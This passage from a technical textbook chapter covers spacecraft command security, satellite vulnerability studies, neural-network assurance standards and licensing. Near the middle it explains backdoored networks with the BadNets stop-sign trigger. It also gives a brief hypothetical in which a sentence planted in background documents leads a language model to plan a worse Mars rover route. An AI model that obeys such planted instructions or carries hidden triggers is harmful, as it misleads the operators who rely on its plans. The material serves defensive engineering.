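The checksum that catches damaged commands does not protect against forged ones, because anyone can calculate it. Authentication uses a message authentication code (MAC), which the control centre calculates from the command and a secret key. Someone without the key cannot produce the right MAC for a new command.

Space agencies agree on communication formats through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). Its Space Data Link Security protocol protects frames, the blocks of data in which a radio link carries commands. A mission can choose authentication, encryption or both. With both, the spacecraft handles each frame in four steps:

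1. It reads an index at the start of the frame and looks up which key and method to use.
2. It calculates the MAC and compares it with the one at the end of the frame.
3. It checks that the frame's sequence number is new.
4. It decrypts the contents and passes the commands on.

A longer MAC is harder to guess. An attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would need about 50 days to try every 32-bit MAC, and about 10²⁸ years to try every 128-bit MAC.

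Encryption hides the contents of a command but does not necessarily protect them from changes. In one common method, the sender combines the command with a secret stream of bits, and each bit of the result is 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. If the command is 0101 and the secret stream is 0011, the encrypted command is 0110. An attacker who cannot read the command can still change the last bit in transit to make it 0111, which the spacecraft decrypts as 0100. A message authentication code (MAC) lets the spacecraft detect the change.

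A MAC alone cannot stop replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and transmits it again later. A command to turn 90 degrees that was sent on Monday will still have a correct MAC on Friday. The sequence number prevents this. If the last number the spacecraft accepted was 1,041 and it allows a window of 100, it will accept only numbers from 1,042 to 1,141, so it rejects a recording of command 1,030. The attacker cannot give the recording a new number, because the MAC covers the number too.

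These measures establish that a recent command came from someone who holds the key. The spacecraft still needs its ordinary limits and monitors, because that person may be mistaken or may have stolen the key.

### Security on board

Security researchers can rarely examine flight software because operators keep it private. In 2023, Willbold and colleagues published a study of the software from three satellites, whose owners had agreed to share it.

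| Satellite | Protection of commands | How the researchers checked their findings |
|---|---|---|
| ESTCube-1, an Estonian university satellite retired in 2015 | None | Ran the software on a rebuilt flight computer |
| OPS-SAT, an ESA test satellite | Encryption on one radio, nothing on the other | Emulated the flight computer |
| Flying Laptop, run by the University of Stuttgart | Encryption without authentication | Read the code |

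Researchers found 13 vulnerabilities and took full control of the flight software of ESTCube-1 and OPS-SAT in the laboratory. They did not attack a satellite in orbit. OPS-SAT had one protected radio and one unprotected radio. Its software included authentication and encryption for the unprotected radio, but its developers had switched them off. That radio also accepted more kinds of commands than the protected one.

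Willbold and colleagues also surveyed 19 professionals, mostly about satellites they had worked on. Of the 17 satellites covered, nine had some protection against outsiders taking control and three had none. Respondents did not know or would not say whether the other five were protected. Five of the nine relied at least partly on keeping the communication format secret, which gives little protection once someone leaks or works out the format. Fourteen respondents mentioned testing individual units of code, but only two mentioned penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with permission.

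The researchers concluded that most small satellites in low orbit outside the big constellations have no protection for their commands. Their survey is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since it was small and entirely European, and only three satellites definitely had no protection. But later work is consistent with their conclusion. In *Unencrypted Flying Objects*, McAmis, Haas and colleagues audited three codebases from US university satellite clubs and found flaws in all of them that someone on the ground could exploit.

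The high cost of ground equipment used to give some extra protection to spacecraft whose operators relied on secrecy. Willbold and colleagues point out that a working ground station for low orbit now costs less than $10,000, and that cloud companies rent out antennas. A probe at Jupiter is much harder to reach without a very large dish, but an attacker who breaks into the operator's network can use the operator's dish.

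Security code can contain flaws. CryptoLib, a NASA library, implements the CCSDS link-security protocol for spacecraft that run cFS. In September 2025, the security company AISLE used an automated analyser to find a flaw in the code that logs CryptoLib in to a key-management service. According to AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*, someone who could alter the login settings could make the computer run commands of their choice. The flaw had been there for three years, and the maintainers fixed it within four days of the report.

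To exploit the vulnerability AISLE found, an attacker would first have needed access to the computer running the software, and AISLE knew of no exploitation. Space.com's headline, *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew*, therefore overstates the finding. OSV's *CVE-2026-21898* describes a different flaw that was reachable over a network. CryptoLib could read beyond the end of its data while processing an incoming frame. The published rating gives a high impact on availability and none on integrity, so an attacker might have crashed the software but could not have used this flaw to forge a command. Security code is unusually exposed to such errors because it has to process untrusted data before it can reject it.

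### Two authorised attacks in orbit

In 2023, a team from Thales attacked the satellite OPS-SAT in orbit with ESA's permission. They uploaded an experiment that looked harmless but contained a weakness, which they later used to reach software that experimenters normally can't access. They then replaced a photograph from the satellite's camera and turned the satellite away from its intended direction. Controllers recovered the satellite by resetting its working memory, the only place where the altered software was running.

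Thales (2023) called the exercise the first of its kind and said the results would help tighten the satellite's security. ESA stressed that the conditions were unusual. OPS-SAT existed to run outsiders' software, which no other ESA satellite does, and Thales had inside information and a copy of the satellite to practise on. The exercise is therefore good evidence that an intruder who already has some access on board can move into more important functions, but it provides little evidence about how easily a stranger could get that access.

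AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat's Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit* describes Moonlighter, a US satellite about the size of a toaster that was designed to be hacked in contests and has no propulsion. An attacker therefore cannot manoeuvre it into another satellite. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* reports that five finalists attempted nine challenges in 2023, seven of which involved hacking Moonlighter itself. The contest showed that teams can practise on real hardware in orbit, but it cannot show how secure an ordinary satellite is, because Moonlighter was built to be hacked.

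### Keeping functions apart

Most satellites have a payload, such as a camera with its own computer, and a bus, which provides power, pointing and communication. If the payload needs only to send data and request power, the bus computer should accept no other messages from it. An attacker who took over the payload's computer could then ruin photographs but could not replace the flight software.

OPS-SAT lacked this separation because its main computer did not check whether commands came from the experimenters' computer or the encrypted radio. An intruder in the experimenters' computer could therefore send commands meant only for controllers, including those that install new flight software. Willbold and colleagues found no connection through which Flying Laptop's payload could command its bus.

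An autonomous planner that has to control the spacecraft can't be completely isolated, but engineers can restrict it to the commands its task requires. Perseverance's planner, for example, has to schedule drives and heating but doesn't need to change encryption keys. Such restrictions would limit the damage an attacker could do by taking over a planner, although bad schedules could still drain the battery.

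### Secure boot and signed updates

An attacker who installs new software can keep control after a restart. Signed updates are meant to prevent this. The developer calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key that stays on the ground. The spacecraft checks the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who steals the public key can't use it to forge signatures, but one who steals the shared secret key that the control centre uses for message authentication codes (MACs) can forge those codes.

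Secure boot repeats the check whenever the computer starts. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, which in turn verifies the one after it. If a signature is wrong, the computer loads a backup copy instead. Secure boot does not stop an attacker from exploiting a running program, but a restart removes anything that exists only in working memory, as it did on OPS-SAT.

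These checks must cover neural networks too. Signing only InnoCube's program would not stop someone from replacing its controller by loading new weights. Engineers should also sign the weights, the monitor's limits, and any thresholds or written prompts that affect the spacecraft's decisions.

A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file was sound when it was signed. A developer may unknowingly sign a neural network that an attacker corrupted during training.

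Old software is also a risk, because a version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Many computers reject any version older than the newest they have installed. But sometimes the older version is the safe one. Airlines had to return to earlier software during the Airbus recall, which a spacecraft with a strict ban on old versions could not have done. The usual solution is to re-sign the old program under a new version number.

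A security fix can take a long time to reach a spacecraft. The ESTCube-1 team told Willbold and colleagues that uploading new software generally took several days to a week, partly because the radio carried only 9,600 bits per second. Operators may need to switch off a vulnerable function until the fix is installed.

### Locking out the owners

A fault in any check that keeps out intruders can also lock out the operators. In the earlier example, if a particle flips the highest bit of the 32-bit sequence counter when it holds 1,041, the counter jumps to 2,147,484,689, and the spacecraft rejects every normal command as old. If a fault resets the counter to zero, recordings of old commands may become valid again. A single wrong bit in the secret key would make every genuine MAC fail.

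Error-correcting memory and spare copies make these faults much rarer, but the spacecraft still needs a way back in. Each method has a cost.

| Recovery method | When it helps | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare keys loaded before launch | A key in use is damaged or stolen | Nothing, unless the spare keys are stolen too |
| An unprotected command that only restarts the computer | The security software has stopped working | Restart the spacecraft repeatedly |
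| Accepting unprotected commands after a long silence | All the keys or the decryption hardware have failed | Block the operators' signal, wait, then take control |
| Returning to the software loaded before launch | An update is faulty or malicious | Bring back flaws that updates had fixed |

Spare keys are usually the best of these, and CCSDS has procedures for managing them from the ground. A common arrangement uses one set of keys for daily commands and a set of master keys only to encrypt new daily keys for sending. If operators suspect that someone has stolen a daily key, they replace it. A stolen master key is much worse because the thief could decrypt the replacements. Operators should therefore keep master keys off the network that handles daily commands.

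Powerful repair commands create a similar conflict. ESTCube-1 and Flying Laptop both had commands that could write to any part of the computer's memory. Willbold and colleagues call these commands dangerous because they give full control to anyone who gets past the access checks. But engineers need this access for unexpected repairs. In 2024, more than 46 years after launch, NASA restored Voyager 1's science data by moving code away from a failed memory chip. Nobody could have written a narrow, safe command for that repair in advance.

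Requiring a separate key for memory commands seems a better compromise than removing them. OPS-SAT's engineers had put some critical commands behind a safety switch, but another command could turn the switch on without further checks. The switch could therefore prevent an operator's mistake, but not a deliberate attack.

The right balance depends on the mission. A satellite in a crowded low orbit is relatively easy to reach by radio, and if it has thrusters, an intruder could steer it into another object. Such a satellite should probably never accept unprotected commands, even if refusing them means losing it. For an old probe in deep space, permanently locking out its operators may be a greater danger than an intruder. Designers also have to consider how long a spacecraft might normally go without contact. A rule that removes protection after ten days of silence would expose a Mars orbiter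 to intruders during many of the routine periods when the Sun interrupts communication.

### Steering without a forged command

Operators command nearly everything a conventional spacecraft does, so protecting those commands protects most of its behaviour. An autonomous spacecraft also acts on measurements, so an attacker who can change them may cause it to choose a harmful action even when every command on board is authentic.

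Suppose a spacecraft is 25 metres from a station and can brake at 0.02 m/s², as in the earlier docking example, but a false signal makes the distance appear to be 100 metres. The monitor will then permit a speed of √(2 × 0.02 × 100), or 2 m/s. At that speed, the spacecraft will hit the station at about 1.7 m/s even if it immediately brakes fully, although the monitor has worked as designed. DART had this kind of error by accident, and an attacker could try to cause it deliberately.

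An attacker can mislead a satellite that navigates by GPS by transmitting stronger imitations of the real signals, a technique called spoofing. Software can easily reject a sudden jump of a kilometre because a satellite's orbit is predictable. A false position that starts out correct and drifts slowly is harder to catch, because the software's own estimate may drift with it. A star tracker or a laser range sensor helps because it does not use GPS signals. Europe's Galileo system now authenticates its navigation messages, which exposes forged ones, but this alone does not rule out genuine signals that someone has recorded and retransmitted.

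Fault protection usually assumes that faults are accidental and that separate sensors seldom fail together. Voting among three GPS receivers does not help if all three accept the same false signal. If a few strange readings can send a satellite into safe mode, an attacker who can produce them can also use the protection itself to keep interrupting the satellite's work. Responses to repeated alarms should therefore include a check for interference, and safe mode must not have weaker command security than normal operation.

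An attacker can also act much earlier, by tampering with the data used to train a network. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that a network trained on deliberately altered pictures could read ordinary road signs well but mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if it carried a particular sticker. This is called a backdoor, and normal testing is unlikely to find it because the network fails only when the trigger is present and the testers don't know what the trigger is.

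Developers of a small network can record where each training example came from and restrict who can change the training data. They can also train a second network on separately gathered data and investigate images on which the two disagree. These methods are impractical for a mission that uses a commercial general-purpose model, because the mission's engineers cannot inspect the enormous collection of text and images the model learned from. They have to limit the effects the model's output can have, as JPL did by simulating and reviewing the two routes that Claude planned for Perseverance.

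Language models are also vulnerable to malicious instructions, known as prompt injection. They receive their orders and reference material as one stream of text and may follow an instruction hidden in the material. If someone had added a sentence to the background documents for those Mars drives saying that rippled sand was the safest surface, the model might have planned a worse route even though nobody had tampered with the rover, the command link or the model. The drivers would probably have noticed, since they examined the sand ripples on the actual route, but an onboard model would have no such reviewer.

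The OWLS system relies on a written description of safe ground, which is a similar weak point because changing a few words could send the rover onto different terrain. Operators should authenticate such a description as carefully as a command to drive. On Mars, tampering with the description is a greater concern than tampering with what the cameras see, because nobody is there to put misleading objects in front of them. In Earth orbit, false sensor data are the more pressing concern because transmitters and other satellites are close.

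### Security requirements in the United States and Europe

NASA's Space System Protection Standard, revised in 2022, requires projects to encrypt commands with approved cryptography. If the main command link is encrypted, any backup link must at least be authenticated, which rules out an open second radio like the one on OPS-SAT. Projects that depend on outside navigation signals must also ensure their systems can withstand interference with those signals or their complete loss. These rules address the command link and part of the sensor problem but do not cover poisoned training data.

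NASA published a broader guide to good security practice in 2023. The US Government Accountability Office criticised the agency in 2024 because the guide was optional and NASA had no plan with a timetable for adding the guide's controls to its rules for buying spacecraft. This matters because secure boot and separation of functions are difficult to add once the hardware exists.

Space Policy Directive 5, which the White House issued in 2020, sets out principles for all US space systems, including private ones. It calls for authenticated or encrypted command links, protection against spoofing and management of supply-chain risks. It also asks operators to make sure they can regain control of a spacecraft, so it covers both keeping attackers out and letting operators back in. But it is mostly guidance, and it creates no general duty for private companies.

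In Europe, the NIS2 directive requires many operators of ground infrastructure that supports space services to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Because its space category covers infrastructure on the ground, the directive would suit an attack like the one on Viasat's network better than a flaw in a satellite's own software. In 2024, ECSS added a standard on security throughout the life of a space system. The standard applies when a customer writes it into a contract.

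In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a Space Act that would extend binding security rules to spacecraft as well as ground systems. The Act would also apply to foreign companies that sell space services in the EU. Under the original proposal, the rules would apply from 2030, so many satellites designed before then could remain in orbit for years with whatever protection their builders chose.

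## Assurance standards and who enforces them

ECSS's standards on safety and software, like the European security standard, bind a company only if a customer writes them into a contract. They specify in advance how much evidence a developer must provide for a given level of possible harm. Otherwise the two sides might argue about this late in the project, when adding a test is slow and expensive.

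### From possible harm to required evidence

Under ECSS standards, engineers start by asking what would happen if each function of a spacecraft failed, and they rate the severity of the worst outcome for each from 1 to 4.

| Severity | Harm to people and property | Harm to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanently disabling injury or severe environmental damage | A failure that spreads to other systems |
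| 2, critical | Temporarily disabling injury or major damage to property | Loss of the mission |
| 3, major | None listed | Major loss of performance |
| 4, minor | None listed | Minor loss of performance |

They then look for independent safeguards, which ECSS calls compensating provisions. A safeguard can be hardware, other software or a procedure people carry out. Without one, severities 1 to 4 put the software in criticality categories A to D respectively. An adequate safeguard moves the software down one category, and a second does not move it any further.

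The category determines how much work the developers must do. An annex to ECSS's *Software* (2025), the general standard for space software, lists which of its requirements apply to each category. ECSS normally also expects a third party to verify software in categories A and B. Customers can adapt the requirements to a project, which engineers call tailoring.

This method excludes the likelihood of software failure because testing can rarely establish it for new software. Developers would also have a strong incentive to produce a low estimate if it could excuse them from testing.

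### Classifying a hazard detector

Suppose a lunar lander uses a neural network to choose a safe landing site in the last minute of descent. The network checks camera images for boulders and steep slopes. If it misclassifies a boulder field as flat ground, the lander may tip over.

The lander could also carry a laser scanner that measures the chosen spot and sends the lander to another one if the ground is too rough. The scanner would have its own processor and conventional software.

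| Lander | Worst result | Network alone | Network with the scanner | Scanner's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed | Loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Crewed | Loss of life | A | B | A |

The scanner's software takes on the category that the network would have had without it. This helps because engineers can verify a slope calculation much more easily than a neural network. But the scanner has to be independent, so it can't rely on the same camera images. It also has to act early enough for the lander to reach another site.

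ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* excludes category A, but the network on a crewed lander would be in category B, and so within the handbook's scope, if it had an adequate safeguard. That safeguard would have to protect the crew whenever the network failed, even seconds before touchdown, when few simple backups are available.

### NASA's classes and independent verification

NASA classifies software mainly by the kind of system it belongs to. Its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and are due to expire in March 2027.

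| Class | Typical software |
|---|---|
| A | Crewed spacecraft |
| B | Uncrewed spacecraft and large aircraft |
| C | Mission support and major test facilities |
| D | Basic science, engineering design and research |
| E | Early concepts and small research tools |
| F | Business and office computing |

NASA would put the lander's network in Class A if the lander carried a crew and in Class B if it did not, whether or not it had a scanner. NASA's classes are therefore not equivalent to Europe's ECSS categories. An ECSS category C program may help to land a spacecraft, while NASA's Class C is largely support software.

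Under NASA's software assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, software gets a separate label, "safety-critical", if a hazard analysis shows that it could contribute to a hazard, controls one, or limits the damage from one. On the crewed lander, both the network and the scanner's software would qualify.

NASA's *HR-39*, guidance on autonomous functions in crewed spacecraft, calls for test cases that achieve full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of safety-critical code. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a lander may shut off its engine only if it is below 2 metres and at least one of two leg sensors detects contact. Testing four of the eight possible combinations of these three conditions is enough for full MC/DC.

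| Below 2 metres | Left leg touches | Right leg touches | Engine off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in altitude, the first and third only in the left leg, and the last two only in the right leg. MC/DC tests a decision's logic but not the earlier events that set its inputs. Mars Polar Lander's software probably failed because it had stored an earlier contact signal, and a program with that fault could pass all four tests. MC/DC, like other kinds of code coverage, also reveals almost nothing about a neural network.

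HR-39 requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to perform, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA adds that the spacecraft should be able to make itself safe even if the crew is incapacitated. Autonomy is a safety requirement for these functions, so a rule that discouraged all autonomous software could put crews in more danger.

NASA also has an independent verification and validation programme in West Virginia, with its own management and funding, so a project manager who is short of money can't simply cancel its work. NASA requires independent verification for its largest projects, including human spaceflight, and for medium-sized projects with a low tolerance for risk. The agency's safety chief can add other projects. Most low-cost missions are not covered, so their developers often do all the checking themselves.

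### Europe's handbook on machine learning

ECSS acknowledges that its existing software requirements are not suited to learned components in critical functions. It published a handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024 to help address this. A working group led by Airbus wrote it, with members from ESA, the French and German space agencies and several companies. ECSS received 180 comments on the draft in a public review.

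Under the guidance, developers should check where the data came from, look for missing or biased examples, and compare the data with the component's operating domain before they choose a model. They then divide the data into a training set, from which the network learns, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set. They should use the test set only once, at the end, because repeatedly adjusting the network after seeing its test results would in effect turn the test set into training data.

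Developers with fewer than about 10,000 examples commonly put 10% in the test set. Suppose the lander's developers have 10,000 images and set aside 1,000 for testing. If only ten of those show boulders in long shadows, software with a perfect score on the ten could still miss 26% of such boulders. ECSS therefore recommends testing important subsets separately, such as dark images or the most dangerous hazards, and collecting more examples where a subset is too small.

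The handbook's rule of thumb for overall performance needs more caution. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real hazards found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score above 0.9 counts as very good, although ECSS notes that the acceptable level depends on the application. A detector with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83 scores just over 0.9 and misses 17% of dangerous boulders. A detector with those two numbers swapped gets the same score but misses only 1% and raises more false alarms. The second detector is safer for a lander, so engineers should set a separate requirement for recall.

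Further model tests use unfamiliar inputs, added noise, deliberately misleading images and flipped bits in the weights. Developers often compress a network to fit on a flight computer, and compression can change the network's outputs. ECSS advises them to repeat the tests on the compressed version and then test it on the flight hardware.

Failure analysis treats the network as a closed box and asks what would happen if its output were wrong. ECSS provides a list of general failure modes, which engineers could apply to the lander like this:

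| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Function not performed | The network produces no hazard map |
| Function performed wrongly | The network marks a boulder as flat ground |
| Wrong timing | The map arrives after the lander has moved on |
| Too little input | Half the camera image is missing |
| Value out of range | The chosen site lies outside the image |
| Wrong data type | The software reads a 16-bit number as a 32-bit one |

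Engineers can do this analysis before anyone has chosen a model. However, most of the difficulty of machine learning is in the second row. Engineers can use the analysis to establish that missing a boulder would be dangerous, but not to predict which boulders the network will miss.

System tests examine the network together with its safeguards, such as a safety cage. For instance, engineers can feed in unfamiliar images to see whether the backup takes over. This can be more informative than another accuracy figure because it shows whether the lander survives the network's mistakes.

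### Guidance without binding force

The handbook contains only recommendations, which a supplier can ignore unless the customer's contract makes them binding. Besides category A, it also leaves out training on board during a mission, and it does not cover attacks on learned components in detail. It deals mainly with networks that learn from collected examples. It has only a short passage on learning by trial and error, even though networks trained this way, such as the controllers on Astrobee and InnoCube, have controlled spacecraft most directly.

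ECSS plans a binding standard for machine learning software but may not have started drafting it. A chart dated October 2025 lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, *Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation*, as a new document "in production or planned" (ECSS, 2025). At that date, no published ECSS standard was devoted to machine learning.

ECSS revised its general software standard in April 2025, but the new edition's list of main changes does not include machine learning. A note in the edition classes code written by generative AI as manually written, so developers cannot treat it like code that a tool generates from a design model. This is sensible, because a language model can mistranslate a design in ways that a tool with fixed rules would not.

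*Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software (PASSIONS)* (PASSIONS Consortium, 2023), a study for ESA, gives some idea of what a binding standard might require. It proposes formal verification, tests and a safety cage for critical learned components, and only simulation and ordinary testing for less critical ones.

When the PASSIONS Consortium tried the available verification tools, it found that they worked only for particular kinds of network and were not ready for industrial use. The consortium had not yet tried its own method on a real project. A standard that made the tools mandatory now could in effect ban learned components from critical functions. A ban may be right for a crewed lander, but the standard should then state it openly, or developers may produce a weak proof just to meet the requirement.

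### An assurance case for a fire detector

ECSS's categories set how much evidence developers should collect. An assurance case is the argument that this evidence supports a claim of safety. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such cases for learned components.

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues applied it to a small wildfire-detection satellite in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (2023). According to the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, a network on the satellite finds active fires and alerts emergency services, while a second network on the ground maps burnt areas. The main hazards are that the satellite misses a fire or reports the wrong location.

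AMLAS has six stages. The figures in this outline are invented.

1. **Scope.** The team describes the satellite, its surroundings and how a wrong answer could cause harm.
2. **Requirements.** It turns the hazards into measurable targets, for example finding 95% of fires above a certain size and placing them within 500 metres.
3. **Data.** It argues that the images include the relevant landscapes, seasons, smoke and cloud, and that their labels are accurate.
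4. **Learning.** It justifies the choice of network and how it trained it.
5. **Verification.** It tests the network on images that played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** It shows that the network still meets its targets on the satellite's computer, with the real camera and the rest of the software.

Each stage adds claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions behind them, so reviewers can challenge any one of them. Suppose the network finds 290 of 300 test fires, or 96.7%, which is above the 95% target. With ten misses, the 3 in the rule of three rises to about 17, so the true miss rate could be as high as 17/300, or 5.7%. That is more than the 5% the target allows, so the result does not support the claim with 95% confidence. The team would need more test fires, a better network or a more modest claim.

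How strong the case must be also depends on how people use the alerts. A missed fire may do little extra harm if firefighters use the satellite alongside lookout towers and phone calls, but it could lead to deaths if they have closed the towers because they trust the satellite. The case would need revision after such a closure, even if nothing on the satellite had changed.

The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* reports that the team tested the system in a realistic mission simulator. The example shows that engineers can write a complete safety argument for a learned component, but not how well such an argument predicts safety in service. Two of the paper's authors also worked for Craft Prospect, the company that led the project, so an outside review would make the case more convincing.

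A well-organised safety case can make an unsafe system look safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Reviewers should therefore look for ways the main claim could be false, as well as checking that each part of the argument has a supporting document.

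### What aviation is preparing

Aviation regulators face a similar problem, but they can stop an aircraft from carrying passengers until they are satisfied. For conventional airliner software, they accept a process that, much like Europe's categories for space software, requires more evidence when a failure would be more dangerous.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a counterpart for learned components, which it calls learning assurance. In an ordinary project, engineers turn requirements into code and then test the code against those requirements. EASA adds a second cycle of development and verification for the neural network. Developers first verify the data and the trained network, then convert the network for the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

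EASA sorts AI applications by how they share work with people. Level 1 applications assist a person, Level 2 applications work with a person as a team, and Level 3 applications act more independently. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, covering Levels 1 and 2, and took comments until February 2026. Space engineers can use the proposal's methods for checking data and neural networks, but many spacecraft functions belong in Level 3, which EASA has left for later.

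Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a more detailed standard that companies could use to show compliance. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The joint group began work in 2019 and has more than 500 members. ECSS's handbook lists 2023 as the planned publication date, but the standard was still a draft in 2025. The delay is understandable, since manufacturers and regulators have to agree on what evidence is sufficient, and the research is still changing.

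### Contracts, agency rules and law

The same technical requirement can have very different force depending on who imposes it.

| Source | Example | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | An ECSS standard named in a purchase agreement | The supplier | The customer |
| Agency rule | NPR 7150.2D | NASA projects, and suppliers through their contracts | NASA engineers and safety staff |
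| Law | US launch and re-entry regulations | Companies that need a licence | A government regulator |

A customer can relax a contract requirement, and NASA can approve exceptions to its own rules. This flexibility is useful when a requirement makes no sense for a mission, but it leaves the decision to an organisation that wants the mission to fly. A regulator, which does not own the spacecraft, can refuse permission. A company that pays for and operates its own satellite has no outside customer to impose ECSS or NASA standards.

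The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and continually supervise private activities in space. It doesn't specify how, and it contains no standard for software.

### What a licence examines

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries, and its main safety concern is the public. Its Part 450 rules, adopted in 2020, limit the expected number of casualties among the general public to 0.0001 for each launch and 0.0001 for each re-entry. For example, if a rocket has a 1% chance of failing over a town, and such a failure would injure 0.005 people on average, the expected number is 0.00005, half the limit.

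Applicants must also identify software that could endanger the public, grade it by criticality and describe how they develop and test it. Such software includes the system that destroys a rocket if it leaves its safe path. On SpaceX's Falcon 9, onboard software has decided when to do this since 2017, without waiting for a person. An autonomous function can therefore pass a strict legal review if its task is narrow and its limits are clear.

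The FAA has used its power to refuse a licence. Varda Space Industries launched a small uncrewed factory in June 2023 without a licence to bring its capsule back. The FAA rejected its application that September, and the capsule stayed in orbit until February 2024, when it landed in Utah with a licence. The FAA then announced that operators of such vehicles would need permission to return before they could launch.

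Supervision is much lighter between launch and re-entry. The FAA can review a payload before launch, but it has no general authority over how a satellite behaves in orbit. The Federal Communications Commission licenses satellite radios and asks applicants about debris. Its 2020 rules limit the chance of hitting a large object to 1 in 1,000, but let applicants assume the risk is zero while a satellite can manoeuvre to avoid collisions. That assumption depends on software the commission does not routinely inspect. The operator generally decides how to test a planner or neural network, and whether to pay for independent verification.

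Until January 2028, US law also largely prevents the FAA from regulating the safety of passengers on commercial spacecraft, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or close calls. Companies instead have to explain the risks to passengers and obtain their written consent. NASA astronauts have more protection because NASA can put its crew-safety requirements into contracts.

France and the United Kingdom require a licence to operate a satellite as well as to launch one, so their rules cover more of its time in orbit than US rules do. In August 2025, a US executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising new kinds of space activity, though its main purpose was to speed up approvals.

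### How strict should the rules be?

The best argument for flexible rules is that strict ones can reduce the number of missions. Suppose an agency has $300 million. It can buy three landers at $100 million each, with a 70% chance of success per lander, or two at $150 million each, with a 90% chance because of extra testing. Buying three gives 2.1 successes on average, compared with 1.8 for two. But if the agency needs only one success, buying two is better, because the chance of at least one success is 99%, compared with 97.3% for three.

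Intuitive Machines took this kind of risk with Odysseus, which in 2024 became the first American commercial lander to reach the Moon's surface intact. Its laser rangefinders did not work because nobody had released a safety switch before launch. The company acknowledged that it had skipped a test firing that could have revealed the problem, to save time and money. The lander tipped over but still returned data. NASA, the main customer, had chosen to buy cheap deliveries and accept that some would fail.

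The lander calculation assumes failures are independent. If the three cheap landers carry the same faulty software, all of them may crash, which is a reason for at least some shared, careful checking even in a low-cost programme. Large constellations have the same weakness, because one bad update can affect thousands of satellites within days.

A spacecraft's low price also does not limit the harm it can do to others. A small satellite without thrusters at an altitude of 400 kilometres usually falls out of orbit within a few years and cannot steer into anything. A similar satellite at 800 kilometres with thrusters could cause a collision whose debris would stay in orbit for a century or more.

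Regulators could therefore leave most onboard software to the operator and concentrate on functions that can harm others, mainly manoeuvring, disposal and re-entry. Applying a full ECSS or NASA process to a camera's software would be expensive for a small company and would not protect anyone else. An independent test of the collision-avoidance software would be cheaper, and regulators could require it before letting an operator count its collision risk as zero.

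## How robots on Earth are made safe

Most robots on Earth work near people, so their safety standards focus first on preventing injuries and largely leave protecting the robot to its owner. Uncrewed planetary missions put protecting the robot first, because nobody is close enough to be hurt or to make repairs. *Robotics* (2025), the main industrial robot standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), excludes space robots from its scope.

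| Machine | Main hazard | Safe state | Human access | Repair | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Hitting or crushing a worker | Stopped, brakes on | Immediate | On site | Tests of many identical arms |
| Service robot | Hitting, trapping or dropping a person | Stopped, still holding its load | Someone nearby, often untrained | Workshop | Contact tests and trials |
| Driverless car | Collision | Parked out of traffic | Remote staff in seconds, a crew in minutes | Depot | Simulation, road tests, fleet record |
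| Planetary rover | Getting stuck or tipping over | Parked, warm, in contact | Commands after minutes or hours | Software only | Ground tests, one vehicle's record |
| Lander in descent | Crash | On the ground, or back in orbit if it can climb | None in time | None | Simulation and partial tests |

### Where an emergency stop works

When someone presses the emergency stop button on an industrial arm, the motors lose power, either at once or after a moment of controlled braking. Springs then clamp brakes onto the joints. The brakes need electricity only to stay open, so a power cut also stops the arm. A well-designed button works even if the control software has crashed or has the wrong position for the arm, and the arm can stay stopped indefinitely until a technician arrives.

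Some machines have to keep working during a stop. A robot lifting a patient must hold on, and a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. A driverless car can stop within seconds, but stopping in a fast lane or on a railway crossing is dangerous, so it usually has to keep driving until it can park. To do that, it still needs working sensors and a correct picture of its situation.

In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road and dragged her about six metres. The manoeuvre was meant to make the car safe, but it caused further harm because the software had misjudged what had happened. Schiaparelli's software made a similar error when it released the parachute early. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger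 (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that this crash and a death involving an Uber test car in 2018 were enough to end driverless programmes.

A rover can stop its wheels almost as safely as a robot arm can stop its joints, but it can't cut all its power, because its electronics need heat to survive. Its safe mode therefore keeps the heaters and radio running. A lander in descent has no equivalent of an emergency stop button, because it would fall if its engine were cut.

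### Standards for arms and service robots

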